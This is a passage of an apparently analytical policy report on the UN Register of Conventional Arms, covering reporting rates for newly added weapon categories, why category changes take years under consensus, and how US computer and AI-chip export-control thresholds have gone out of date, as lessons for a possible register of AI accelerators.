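Reporting would remain voluntary under an eighth category, and governments can already report their small arms transfers if they want to. The change would matter most to governments that buy or sell thousands of rifles in a year and still file a nil return. They would have to report the rifles, knowingly submit an incomplete return or stop reporting altogether. Supporters are more optimistic than opponents that these governments would report the rifles, and the 2016 experts had too little evidence to say which side was right.

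## Did states report the weapons that were added?

For each year from 2003 to 2006, only 5 to 13 of the about 117 governments that submitted a return reported the mortars and portable missiles that the 2003 review added. Reporting of small arms eventually became much more common, partly because of the Arms Trade Treaty. The published totals do not count smaller warships and armed drones separately.

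### Mortars and portable missiles

Holtom searched the returns for 2003–2006 for artillery of 75–99 mm and for MANPADS, and found that 25 governments had used the new entries at least once. More than half of all returns were nil returns, so a fairer measure excludes them. Among governments with something to declare, 20 to 27 percent listed one of the new weapons for 2003, 2005 and 2006, and fewer than 10 percent did for 2004. These low shares do not necessarily mean that governments failed to report, since a country that traded none of these weapons in a given year had none to declare.

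Thirteen of the 25 states listed light artillery. None of the thirteen was African, although the experts had lowered the minimum calibre partly for Africa's benefit. Russia left a shipment to Côte d'Ivoire out of its own report, and the shipment appears in the register only because it crossed Belarus, which reported it.

A few large entries make up much of the quantities reported. About two-thirds of the light artillery was a single transfer of 2,422 mortars from Israel to Brazil in 2005. More than half of all the weapons Holtom counted did not belong in these categories, mostly because Jordan declared some 6,000 Russian anti-tank grenade launchers as missiles. Jordan may have wanted to be open or may have misread the form. Nearly half of the MANPADS launchers were 549 demilitarised or destroyed firing units that the United States imported from Bulgaria.

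National export reports were not detailed enough to show what share of the trade these figures covered, so Holtom compared exporters' returns with importers'. Of 77 entries, 10 matched exactly and 8 matched partly. For example, Hungary reported sending 237 mortars to Bulgaria, and Bulgaria reported receiving 236. Australia and Sweden listed the same missile transfer, but neither gave a number.

For another 48 entries, both governments sent a return for that year but only one listed the transfer. In 11 cases the other government sent no return, so most of the gaps came from governments that were taking part. Some of these gaps may not be real omissions, because Holtom could identify a light mortar only if the government had described it.

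### Smaller warships and armed drones

The lower warship threshold first applied to returns covering 2006. All warships share one line on the form, so a reader can identify a newly covered ship, such as one of 600 tonnes, only if the government names it and the reader looks up its displacement. Drones should be easier to count because they have had their own sub-category since 2016. But UNODA's summary of the returns it received in 2024 gives only totals for major weapons, with 35 governments reporting exports and 32 reporting imports, and does not separate out drones. To calculate a reporting rate for either addition, someone would have to compare the individual returns with outside records.

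In *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, Wezeman and Wezeman compared reported deliveries of crewed aircraft with other public records. The United States reported delivering 44 combat aircraft to seven countries in 2022. Other records show at least 17 more, including 12 for Qatar, so the return covered at most 72 percent of known deliveries. Crewed combat aircraft are a long-established category, and the United States publishes a lot about its arms sales, so there is no obvious reason to expect more complete reporting for drones.

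### Small arms

Only five governments a year reported small arms transfers for 2003–2005. For 2006, the first year with a standard form, 36 submitted the form or equivalent information. Holtom considers the form the main reason for the increase. Mali and Swaziland reported to the Register for the first time, and Antigua and Barbuda, Haiti and Senegal, which had consistently filed nil returns, declared imports.

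By 2024 the figure had reached 56 of 69 governments, or 81 percent. But members of the Arms Trade Treaty already have to report small arms under the treaty. They can let its secretariat pass their reports to UNODA, which counts them as returns to the Register. According to August 2026 slides from the Arms Trade Treaty, members shared 41 of their reports on 2023 transfers this way. Many of the 56 governments' returns may therefore be copies of their treaty reports.

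The fall in reporting on national production and military holdings, which the treaty does not require, supports this explanation. Twenty-nine governments reported on production and 31 on holdings for 2001. In 2024, only 5 reported on production and 15 on holdings. The higher status of small arms in the Register may also have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the treaty's.

The early small arms returns covered only a fraction of the known trade. Ukraine published figures at home for about 510,000 small arms and light weapons that it exported in 2004–2006, but did not send them to the Register. That is more than half the number that all governments together reported as background information for 2003–2006. Neither Russia nor Venezuela reported the 100,000 Russian rifles that Venezuela received in 2006. For Afghanistan, the returns listed about 45,000 weapons, while NATO and the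 press reported at least another 90,000 by 2007, so the Register captured at most about a third of the known total. Holtom chose these cases to illustrate gaps, so they are not a representative sample.

Even when both governments submitted small arms data for the same year, only about 9 percent of entries matched exactly and another 20 percent matched partly. Holtom thought low rates were unsurprising in the first years of reporting.

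### How many governments report at all

In 2001, a record 126 countries reported, and their returns named another 27 as buyers or sellers, according to the United Nations report on the 2003 review.

| Year of transfers | Returns | Nil returns | Other returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 126 | 77 | 49 |
| 2003 | 115 | 66 | 49 |
| 2004 | 117 | 64 | 53 |
| 2005 | 118 | 70 | 48 |
| 2006 | 117 | 61 | 56 |
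| 2023 | 69 | 8 | 61 |

Between 2001 and 2023, the total number of reports fell by 57, while the number of nil returns fell by 69. At first sight, the total fell only because fewer governments with nothing to declare submitted reports.

This slightly overstates the case, because some of the 61 other returns for 2023 probably listed only small arms, and governments with only small arms to report would have filed nil returns in 2001. UNODA's counts of exporters and importers imply that between 35 and 61 governments reported major weapons for 2023, compared with 49 for 2001. Even if only 35 did, governments with no major weapons to declare account for 43 of the 57 lost returns.

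That helps explain how the Register can still cover most of the arms trade by volume when so few states report. But this coverage depends on the large exporters, and Russia, the second largest, did not report for 2022. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan, four of the ten largest importers, did not report for that year either.

### A record low or a recovery?

In December 2024, Schiaffino, the chair of the latest expert group, called participation a record low, according to Ebo. A year later, the General Assembly found in resolution 80/28 that participation had been higher in 2020–2024 than in 2016–2019.

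Schiaffino's remark fits 2021 better than 2024. Wezeman and Wezeman count 41 returns in 2021, an all-time low, then 56 in 2022 and 70 in 2023. UNODA's figures are somewhat higher, at 62 in 2022 and 72 in 2023. Participation in 2024 was low by the standards of the early 2000s but well above the 2021 figure. The Assembly compared periods of several years, so its finding can be correct even though the later period included the 2021 low.

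Late returns also change the totals. UNODA's yearbook for 2024 gives both 65 and 69 as the number of returns that year. The Arms Trade Treaty slides, which add returns on UNODA's website to those in the Register's database, give these totals as of August 2026:

| Year of transfers | Returns to the Register | Treaty reports shared with UNODA |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 31 |
| 2022 | 79 | 35 |
| 2023 | 72 | 41 |
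| 2024 | 76 | 41 |
| 2025 | 72 | 41 |

The total for 2025 may still rise, since the deadline had passed less than three months earlier.

UNODA attributes the higher participation of 2022–2024 partly to the sharing arrangement. If the 41 governments whose reports for 2023 were shared sent nothing else, only 31 governments reported to the Register directly. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 41 may also have reported directly. Still, the number of governments that report separately to the Register may be much lower than the number whose data it receives.

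### Did a wider scope drive governments away?

The best evidence for this claim is that participation and the number of nil returns both fell by 11 between 2001 and 2003. This fits the 2000 group's worry about lower thresholds.

But the fall in participation may have begun before the experts changed the definitions. By the end of July 2003, 114 governments had reported for 2002, when the old definitions still applied, although late returns may have raised that total. Earlier still, six governments that had filed nil returns for 2000 sent nothing for 2001. After 2003, participation held steady for three years.

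When the 2006 review lowered the warship threshold and introduced the small arms form, the number of returns fell only from 118 to 117. African participation was still at its peak for 2003. It had almost vanished by 2012–2015, even though the experts had not changed any category description since 2006. African governments sent 8 returns in 2024.

In 2022 the experts added armed helicopter drones and a description of small arms. The number of returns then rose, but the wider scope may not have been the reason. Ten more countries in the Americas reported in 2023, after UNODA made a special effort to encourage participation. The United States, which had missed the previous year because of staffing problems, filed returns for two years.

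These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the new definitions because every government received them at the same time, leaving no unaffected group to compare. The reviews also coincided with training workshops, new forms and, later, the treaty. A better test would take governments that had regularly filed nil returns and compare those importing 82 mm mortars in 2003 with those that weren't. Exporters' returns could identify some of the importers, but Holtom's figures show how many transfers those returns would miss.

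The totals make a large, immediate drop in participation unlikely. But they can't rule out that a new definition discouraged a few governments from taking part, especially if others joined for unrelated reasons.

### How a new definition breaks the series

Israel's 2,422 mortars would not have counted as artillery under the old 100 mm threshold, so a graph of artillery transfers that includes them shows a jump in 2005 partly because the definition changed. To compare earlier and later years, a researcher has to remove everything under 100 mm, which is possible only where governments gave the calibre or model. MANPADS are easier to compare because the 2003 group gave them their own line. Armed drones are harder because governments could report them as ordinary combat aircraft before the 2016 change.

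A register of AI accelerators would have the same problem each time it changed its threshold. Nobody could recalculate earlier years' totals if governments had reported only the number of chips above the old threshold. Reports that also named the chip models would let researchers apply one threshold to every year, at least for chips that had been reportable all along.

New definitions can also create mismatches when both governments report correctly. Suppose a shipment of 82 mm mortars left the exporter in December 2002 and arrived in January 2003. The importer should report it under the new threshold, but the exporter need not, because the old threshold applied when the shipment left. Governments already disagreed about how to date transfers before the change. The 2003 group blamed many mismatches on the lack of a common definition of a transfer, which led governments to report the same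 delivery in different years.

The reporting forms also overlap. The Netherlands reported 81 mm mortars from Norway as artillery, and the same transfer appeared in the background information on small arms. Anyone who adds the two sets of figures counts those mortars twice.

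## Why does changing a category take so long?

Eleven expert groups have reviewed the Register since the 1992 panel, and only four changed a category's description. The 2013 group told governments where to report armed drones without changing the text, and the 2024–2025 group appears to have changed no category.

The table counts the delay for each change from the first review with a record of the proposal to the review that adopted it.

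| Change | First recorded | Adopted | Delay | Reviews that did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery threshold cut to 75 mm | 1994 | 2003 | 9 years | 3 |
| MANPADS added | 2000 | 2003 | 3 years | 1 |
| Warship threshold cut to 500 tonnes | 1994, as 400 tonnes | 2006 | 12 years | 4 |
| Fixed-wing armed drones named | 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | 3 |
| Rotary-wing armed drones named | 2016 | 2022 | 6 years | 2 |

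The median delay is nine years, or three failed reviews. Some of the starting dates are debatable. The 1994 proposal on ground-to-air missiles overlapped with the later one on MANPADS, and the United Nations report on the 2003 review mentions a discussion of unmanned aerial vehicles, three years before the date in the table. Using the earliest defensible date for every change raises the median to 12 years.

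The table understates how long changes take because it includes only proposals that succeeded. The Assembly raised the inclusion of national production in 1991, the Chinese member of the 1992 panel proposed adding tanker aircraft, and experts have discussed a shorter missile range since 1994 and a small arms category since 2000. None of these proposals had succeeded by 2025, 25 years after discussion of the most recent one began.

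### Every threshold has gone down

Every numerical change has lowered a threshold. The 1992 panel lowered the thresholds for guns on armoured vehicles and for warships, and later groups lowered the threshold for artillery and lowered the one for warships again. None of the proposals in the 2003 and 2016 reports would have raised a threshold.

No group has removed a weapon from the categories since governments began reporting in 1993. The 1992 panel had already excluded ground-to-air missiles by then. The 2016 group came closest to removing one when it gave drones their own sub-category and added the word "manned" to the description of ordinary combat aircraft.

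Experts had little reason to raise a threshold for tanks, for example. The 2003 group observed that some new tanks were heavier and had larger guns, while others were lighter but still weighed at least 16.5 tonnes. The existing description covered both. A higher minimum would only have removed older and lighter tanks, which can still fight.

A register of AI accelerators would probably need to raise its threshold from time to time, because a threshold that covers only the most powerful chips today will cover ordinary ones later. The UN Register offers no example of governments agreeing to stop reporting something. Governments might welcome less paperwork, but one that wanted to watch a rival's purchases could object to losing the information.

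### What consensus explains

Under the consensus rule, a single government can block a proposal without persuading anyone else. The 75 mm artillery threshold failed this way in 1997, even though, by Kervers's account, no expert really opposed it on substance.

Whether a group changes a category seems to depend more on what its governments want than on how many of them there are. Smaller groups have fewer possible objectors, but they haven't made more changes. The 2000 group had experts from 22 countries and changed nothing, while the 2003 group had experts from 24 and changed two categories. The United Nations report on the 2016 review lists members from 16 countries, and that group changed one category. The 2019 group had members from 15 and changed none.

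The Assembly could avoid the need for agreement among the experts by voting on a new description itself. It has been willing to set the experts' agenda, as when it asked the 2000 group to consider weapons of mass destruction, but a majority vote can't make them agree.

The Assembly has probably left the drafting to consensus because reporting is voluntary. Outvoted governments could ignore the new description, so a vote would produce little extra reporting from them. This is a reasonable argument for letting each government decide what it reports, but a weaker one for letting a single government decide what everyone else is asked to report. In 1997 Egypt, which had not reported since the Register's first year, could still keep mortars off the form for governments that were willing to declare them.

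### Three years between attempts

Each failed attempt delays a proposal by another three years, though the delay after the 2009 review was four. If reviews had been annual and the number of refusals the same, the artillery threshold would have changed in 1997.

Annual reviews might just have produced more refusals. The pressure to add MANPADS built up in 2001 and 2002, so an extra meeting in 2001 would probably not have added them. Rotary-wing drones are a better example of delay caused by the review schedule. The 2016 group had a draft ready and was waiting for evidence that countries were trading these drones. A body that met every year could have adopted the draft soon after the evidence appeared.

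The length of the meetings explains less of the delay. The 2000 group met for five weeks and changed no category, while the 2016 group met for three weeks, changed one category and started the small arms trial. Still, the groups have a lot to discuss besides the categories. Only seven of the 114 numbered paragraphs in the 2003 report go through the categories one by one. Much of the rest deals with participation, regional workshops, forms, contact points and the website.

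Short sessions in two cities can also limit who takes part. The 2016 report lists the experts from Nigeria and from Trinidad and Tobago only for the session in New York, where both worked at their countries' missions, and not for the two sessions in Geneva. These two experts were the only African and Caribbean members of a group that was deciding how to treat small arms, a subject of particular concern in both regions.

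### Bargaining over several issues at once

A government with a veto can block a proposal it doesn't object to in order to get something else. Kervers writes that linkage to weapons of mass destruction dominated the final meetings in 1997. To settle the matter and get its report adopted, the group acknowledged the concerns in the report, and some people expected this to allow later work on the Register's scope. But governments revived the link in a draft resolution at that autumn's General Assembly.

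Bargaining of this kind may also have helped some changes through. All four groups that changed a category also did something for small arms:

| Review | Category change | Change for small arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Artillery and MANPADS | Recommendation on voluntary information |
| 2006 | Warships | Standard form |
| 2016 | Fixed-wing armed drones | Trial of parallel reporting |
| 2022 | Rotary-wing armed drones | Agreed description |

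This may reflect trades between governments that cared about different weapons, or governments may have been more cooperative in some years and agreed on several things independently. The meetings were closed, so we can't tell from the published reports. The 2019 group also made small arms reporting routine without changing a category. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about handing thresholds to a purely technical committee. Such a committee could more easily keep nuclear weapons off its agenda, but it would have less to offer a reluctant member.

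### Fear of the next proposal

The 2003 group called its change for MANPADS an "exception", and that label seems to have worked, since no group has added another kind of ground-to-air missile in the more than twenty years since. The label made the MANPADS change possible but probably made similar changes harder.

Governments had good reason to expect further demands. The 35 mm artillery threshold that failed in 2003 was still on the list of proposals in 2016. That list also included a 150-tonne threshold for warships, although the warship threshold had been cut to 500 tonnes ten years earlier.

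The need for consensus adds to the delay, because a new category description is as hard to change as the old one. A government that accepts a lower threshold and later regrets it would need every other member's agreement to raise it again. Governments are sensible to take their time over a change they may never be able to undo, even if the proposal looks harmless.

The small arms trial was meant to be reversible. The next review could have ended it, which helped the 2016 group agree. But parallel reporting then became routine, and a government that accepted it only as an experiment may be warier of the next trial.

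### A small secretariat

In 1994 the Assembly approved three full-time staff for the Register: a senior political affairs officer, a junior one and a general service employee. The 2003 group found that support had declined steadily since the UN reorganised its disarmament department in 1998, even though the Register's workload had grown. The department had lacked the money to study whether governments could file their returns electronically.

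The fall in staffing probably hurt reporting more than it slowed the reviews. The 1994 and 1997 groups met before the decline and made no adjustments, while the 2003 group made the first ones after staffing had been falling for about five years. Secretariat staff had no vote on changes, and the artillery proposal didn't fail for lack of research.

More staff could help where a decision depends on evidence. In 2016 the experts asked their successors to follow the trade in rotary-wing drones, but expert groups exist only while a review is under way. A permanent office could have collected examples between reviews and had them ready for the next group's first meeting.

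### Reporting without a new category

Governments can report more than the descriptions require. The 2003 group noted that between 1992 and 2001 some governments had included weapons outside the seven categories in their background information. Almost all of the 49 governments that reported transfers for 2001 also named models or types in the remarks column, although they did not have to.

This lets a government that wants to be open act without waiting for a review, so it has less reason to work on changing the text. The effect is probably strongest for small arms, which have had their own reporting form since 2006.

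The option of voluntary reporting explains the slow pace of change less well for mortars and warships. African governments wanted to know what their neighbours were importing, and reporting their own mortars voluntarily would not have told them. A voluntary option mostly satisfies governments that want to show their own openness. Governments that want information from reluctant states still need a request addressed to all states, and even that may not be enough.

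### When other rules borrow the categories

Other agreements and sanctions have borrowed the register's category descriptions, sometimes with binding effect. This makes the categories harder to change than one would expect of a register that, unlike a treaty, is voluntary.

The inter-American convention of 1999 uses the Register's categories but makes reporting mandatory. Its members must notify the Organization of American States within 90 days of bringing a new weapon into service, whether they imported it or produced it themselves. Governments at the UN, by contrast, have never agreed to treat national production the same way as transfers. Only eight countries had ratified the convention by August 2003.

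The Security Council also used the Register's definitions, which were written to encourage openness, to help determine which arms sales were illegal. In resolution 1718 of October 2006, it banned the supply to North Korea of weapons in the seven categories "as defined for the purposes of" the Register, and in resolution 1929 of June 2010 it used the same list for Iran.

The timing of the North Korean embargo shows how awkward this can be. When the Council voted, a 600-tonne patrol ship armed only with a deck gun fell below the Register's warship threshold. Less than eight weeks later, the Assembly lowered the threshold to 500 tonnes, which brought such a ship into the category. The Council had not specified whether the embargo used the definition in force on the day of the vote or would change with later revisions.

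Russia had a contract to sell Iran its S-300 air-defence system, and in June 2010 its foreign ministry said the embargo did not cover such systems because the Register included only portable ground-to-air missiles. President Dmitry Medvedev banned the delivery by decree that September anyway. The ministry could not have made this argument if the experts had added all ground-to-air missiles to the Register in 2003.

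In October 2025, Russia cited this use of the Register as one reason for its scepticism about a wider scope. Its delegate named no country, according to the automatic transcript by UN Transcripts. Less than a month earlier, the UN had restored its sanctions on Iran, including the 2010 embargo, over Russia's objections.

The concern is legitimate, but blocking changes to the Register gives limited protection because the Security Council can write its own list of weapons. In 2009 it extended the North Korean embargo to almost all arms. Russia can also veto embargoes in the Council, and it voted for both embargoes.

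The Council's borrowing of the categories for embargoes doesn't explain most of the delay either. Expert groups had considered the artillery and warship proposals for years before the Council first used the categories in an embargo. Two of the five groups that met before that embargo changed a category, compared with two of the six since. That is a slight slowdown at most, and the numbers are too small to attribute it to embargoes.

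### A fixed date in the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty handles changing definitions by fixing a date. Under Article 5(3), a member's national definitions of the seven categories must cover at least what the Register's descriptions covered when the treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, though they can cover more. The minimum therefore includes 75 mm mortars, 500-tonne warships and MANPADS, but not the later wording on drones.

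This should make the Register easier to revise. The first review after the treaty entered into force changed a category, which the previous two reviews had not done. But that is only one case, and the growing number of armed drones may also explain the change.

The disadvantage is that the treaty's minimum can now become outdated separately from the register. Treaty members discussed their own problems with scope in 2026, according to a summary that Control Arms (2026), a campaigning coalition, wrote before that August's conference. Many members still have no comprehensive national list of the weapons they control, and some have older lists organised by different categories. Some delegates proposed an informal technical group to continue the work. Others objected that money was short, that the group might duplicate existing work, and that members were already preparing a five-year strategy.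 The working group recommended further discussion and put off a decision on the technical group.

The Small Arms Survey, a research institute, raised uncrewed maritime systems with Panama and the UN's disarmament research institute as part of a wider gap in maritime security. The resulting recommendation only encouraged members to consider maritime security "where applicable and appropriate". Control Arms said this was far more limited than the original proposal and warned that repeated calls for dialogue could leave the agenda without a clear direction.

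The Register's consensus rule does not bind the treaty's members. Article 20 lets them adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority if they have tried and failed to reach consensus, although an amendment binds only the members that accept it. Even so, they had not managed to set up an informal group to discuss scope. Being able to outvote a single objector doesn't help much when many governments would rather wait.

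### The case for slow change

Some officials have defended slow change. In February 2003, officials from Southeast Asian countries met in Bali to discuss the Register, and most seemed to favour a pragmatic approach that allowed progress "without endangering the instrument's future". They had wide participation to protect, since by then over 90 governments were reporting in almost every year, although the system was voluntary.

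One benefit of slow change is consistent data. The description of a battle tank has not changed since 1991, so a researcher can compare tank transfers across more than three decades without adjusting for new definitions.

But a category can cover less over time even if its description stays the same. The figures for warships remain comparable from year to year, yet they cover a shrinking share of the vessels that can sink a ship, because most of the uncrewed vessels that García García and colleagues studied fall outside the category. Missing national reports have also damaged the series, probably more than any new definition has.

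Consensus may also give governments a sense of ownership, since a government whose own expert approved a description can hardly complain that others imposed it. Kervers thought critics dwelt too much on the failures of 1994 and 1997 and overlooked the value of having governments reaffirm the Register together. He noted that the Register had gained acceptance even within military establishments, which do not usually like publishing what they buy.

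But a sense of ownership has not been enough to keep governments reporting. Far fewer submit reports now than at the 2001 peak, even though no expert group has imposed a change on any of its members. Participation might have fallen further if the Assembly had forced changes through, but it never tried, so there is no case to compare.

The principle that no state should be outvoted makes most sense when a decision creates obligations or may later help define an embargo, and is harder to defend when states are only asked to report voluntarily. In 1997 it protected Egypt from losing a vote, but the governments that wanted mortars reported had to wait another six years.

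The new threshold for mortars took a frustrating nine years to agree, but it still covered an active trade because armies were buying the same 82 mm weapons in 2003 as in 1994. For a product that manufacturers replace every two or three years, a threshold that took that long would cover equipment that few people were still buying.

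## How quickly have thresholds for computing hardware gone out of date?

No international register of computers or chips exists, so the best record of how quickly their thresholds go out of date comes from export controls. These controls are binding, unlike the Register, so companies have more reason to avoid crossing an export threshold than a reporting one. But both systems need a number to separate the equipment governments care about from the rest, and the United States has been revising its computer thresholds for more than thirty years.

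### From 195 to 190,000 in ten years

In the 1990s US rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a peak speed that engineers calculated from the hardware's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a study for the US Congress, traces the thresholds from 1992. From 1996 the government set different thresholds for four groups of countries. The later rows of the table give those for the group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

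| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the China–Russia group |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in the group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same |

The last five increases came within two and a half years. Between 1996 and 2002 the threshold doubled about every 15 months on average.

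The 1996 threshold had some support from a study by Stanford researchers, which concluded, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become increasingly ineffective. Later increases mostly followed the market. The 2002 threshold was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium processor, because a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000 MTOPS.

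GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticises the official justification for the 2002 increase for focusing on how widely such computers were available, when the law also required the president to assess their military uses. The objection is fair, since wider availability does not make a computer less useful for designing weapons. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, a speed that had needed no licence since 1994.

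In 1997 Congress created the closest thing to a reporting threshold in this history. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the China–Russia group, and a higher threshold could take effect only six months after the president justified it to Congress. In August 2000 President Clinton proposed raising the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), published in the Federal Register, gives 26 February 2001 as the date the change would take effect, but Clinton had announced the next revision by then.

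Officials also had to check where the computers went. In January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

### A new measure in 2006

By then many experts considered the measure itself a problem. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common export control lists, decided to replace it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the decision into US law the following April and gave the reasons. MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very fast for multimedia, and so overstated their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also rated collections of ordinary processors as highly as specialised vector supercomputers, even though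 the supercomputers mattered more for national security.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It equals a computer's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The first threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A computer without vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), while a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion.

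The bureau expected the change to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90 percent, which meant six fewer applications in six months. The old threshold already covered so few exports that a register using it would have received mostly nil returns.

Changing the main threshold did not automatically update every rule that depended on it. One clause exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress. The exemption stopped applying to anything in 1998, when the main threshold rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" it until 2006. That year, the United States still had a threshold of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, for countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

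Wassenaar's members have since raised the threshold of 0.75 at least seven times. It reached 12.5 in 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), and 16 a year later, the trade journal WorldECR (2017) reported. By the end of 2022 it was 29. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 in March 2023, partly because servers with 32 processors were again approaching the limit. Members thought 70 would leave room for "a few years' growth". Since 2006 the threshold has doubled about every two and a half years.

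Wassenaar decides by consensus, as the UN expert groups do, but it revises its lists every year, so consensus alone doesn't prevent frequent changes. Its increases in the computing threshold were probably easier to agree on than reductions in the Register's thresholds, because they gave companies in every member state more freedom, whereas reductions in the Register give governments more to report. Even so, the increase agreed in December 2021 took 15 months to reach US law.

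### Thresholds for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States, acting without Wassenaar, introduced controls aimed specifically at AI chips. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a name added a year later. TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The count is doubled because each step contains two operations.

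NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting the multiplication and the addition in each step separately. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is almost the same when calculated that way. If the results differ, the highest is used, and speed gains from skipping zeros in the data are excluded.

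The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's older A100 only just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with link speeds of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, but could still be exported because its link speed was below the limit.

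A year later the government closed this gap. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test with two simpler paragraphs, which dropped link speed and added performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with newer, non-planar transistors. The government added it to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by using more small, efficient chips.

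| TPP | Performance density | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Stricter |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lighter |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lighter |

The next table applies both rules to five NVIDIA chips. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and the B300 was the company's fastest data-centre chip of 2025.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
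|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Not covered: slow link | Covered |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered: low TPP | Not covered |
| RTX 4090 | 330 × 16 | 5,280 | 8.7 | Not covered: slow link | Covered |
| B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | About 35 | Covered | Covered |

In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The threshold is 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. It applies to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor.

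The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, kept the chip thresholds but extended licensing to most of the world. It also limited how much computing power many countries could import. The standard allocation up to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the framework.

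US policy on chip sales to China then changed several times, but the 4,800 threshold stayed the same. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, although the chip was within the published limits. That summer it agreed to grant licences. In December it approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected customers, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. A rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

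The same market now had two thresholds. Chips at or above 4,800 still needed a licence, but the government would seriously consider granting one for chips up to 21,000.

### How fast do the chips improve?

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It fits exponential trends to the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025.

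| Property | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit computing speed | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit computing speed | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit computing speed | 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years |
| Price at release | 5.03 years |

If 16-bit speed keeps doubling every 1.43 years, a typical new chip will be about 4.3 times as fast after three years, the usual interval between reviews of the Register. After nine years, the median delay for a change to the Register's categories, it will be about 78 times as fast.

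These projections depend heavily on which chips one counts. The research group Epoch AI studied 170 devices of many kinds and found that 16-bit speed grew by 36 percent a year, compared with 62 percent in the NVIDIA study. At Epoch's rate, a chip would be 2.5 times as fast after three years and 16 times as fast after nine. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Epoch gives too much weight to seldom-used devices and wrongly separates a chip's specialised AI circuits from its general-purpose ones. Their own trend includes a large jump around 2017, when NVIDIA introduced those specialised circuits, and such a jump may not happen again.

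As a rough check, the TPP of NVIDIA's best chip rose from 4,992 in 2020 to 56,000 in 2025, doubling about every 1.4 years.

### Ordinary products grow past the threshold

The simplest way for a threshold to fail is for everyday products to become fast enough to exceed it. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 threshold of 7,000 MTOPS, which the government had set for high-performance machines.

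The performance threshold for AI chips was out of date almost at once. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale for $1,599 in October 2022, the same month as the first AI chip rule, and its TPP was already above the threshold of 4,800. The rule did not cover the card because it applied only to chips with fast connections to other chips, which gaming cards lack. The government dropped that condition a year later, and the card became covered. The 2023 rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800, so the card did not qualify.

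A register with a threshold of 4,800 TPP and no other test would cover individual gaming cards. A single card is of little interest to a foreign ministry, and customs officials would have trouble counting them all. Raising the threshold enough to exclude these cards would also exclude some older data-centre chips that buyers install by the thousand, such as the A100, which has a slightly lower TPP than the RTX 4090 gaming card.

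### Makers design just below it

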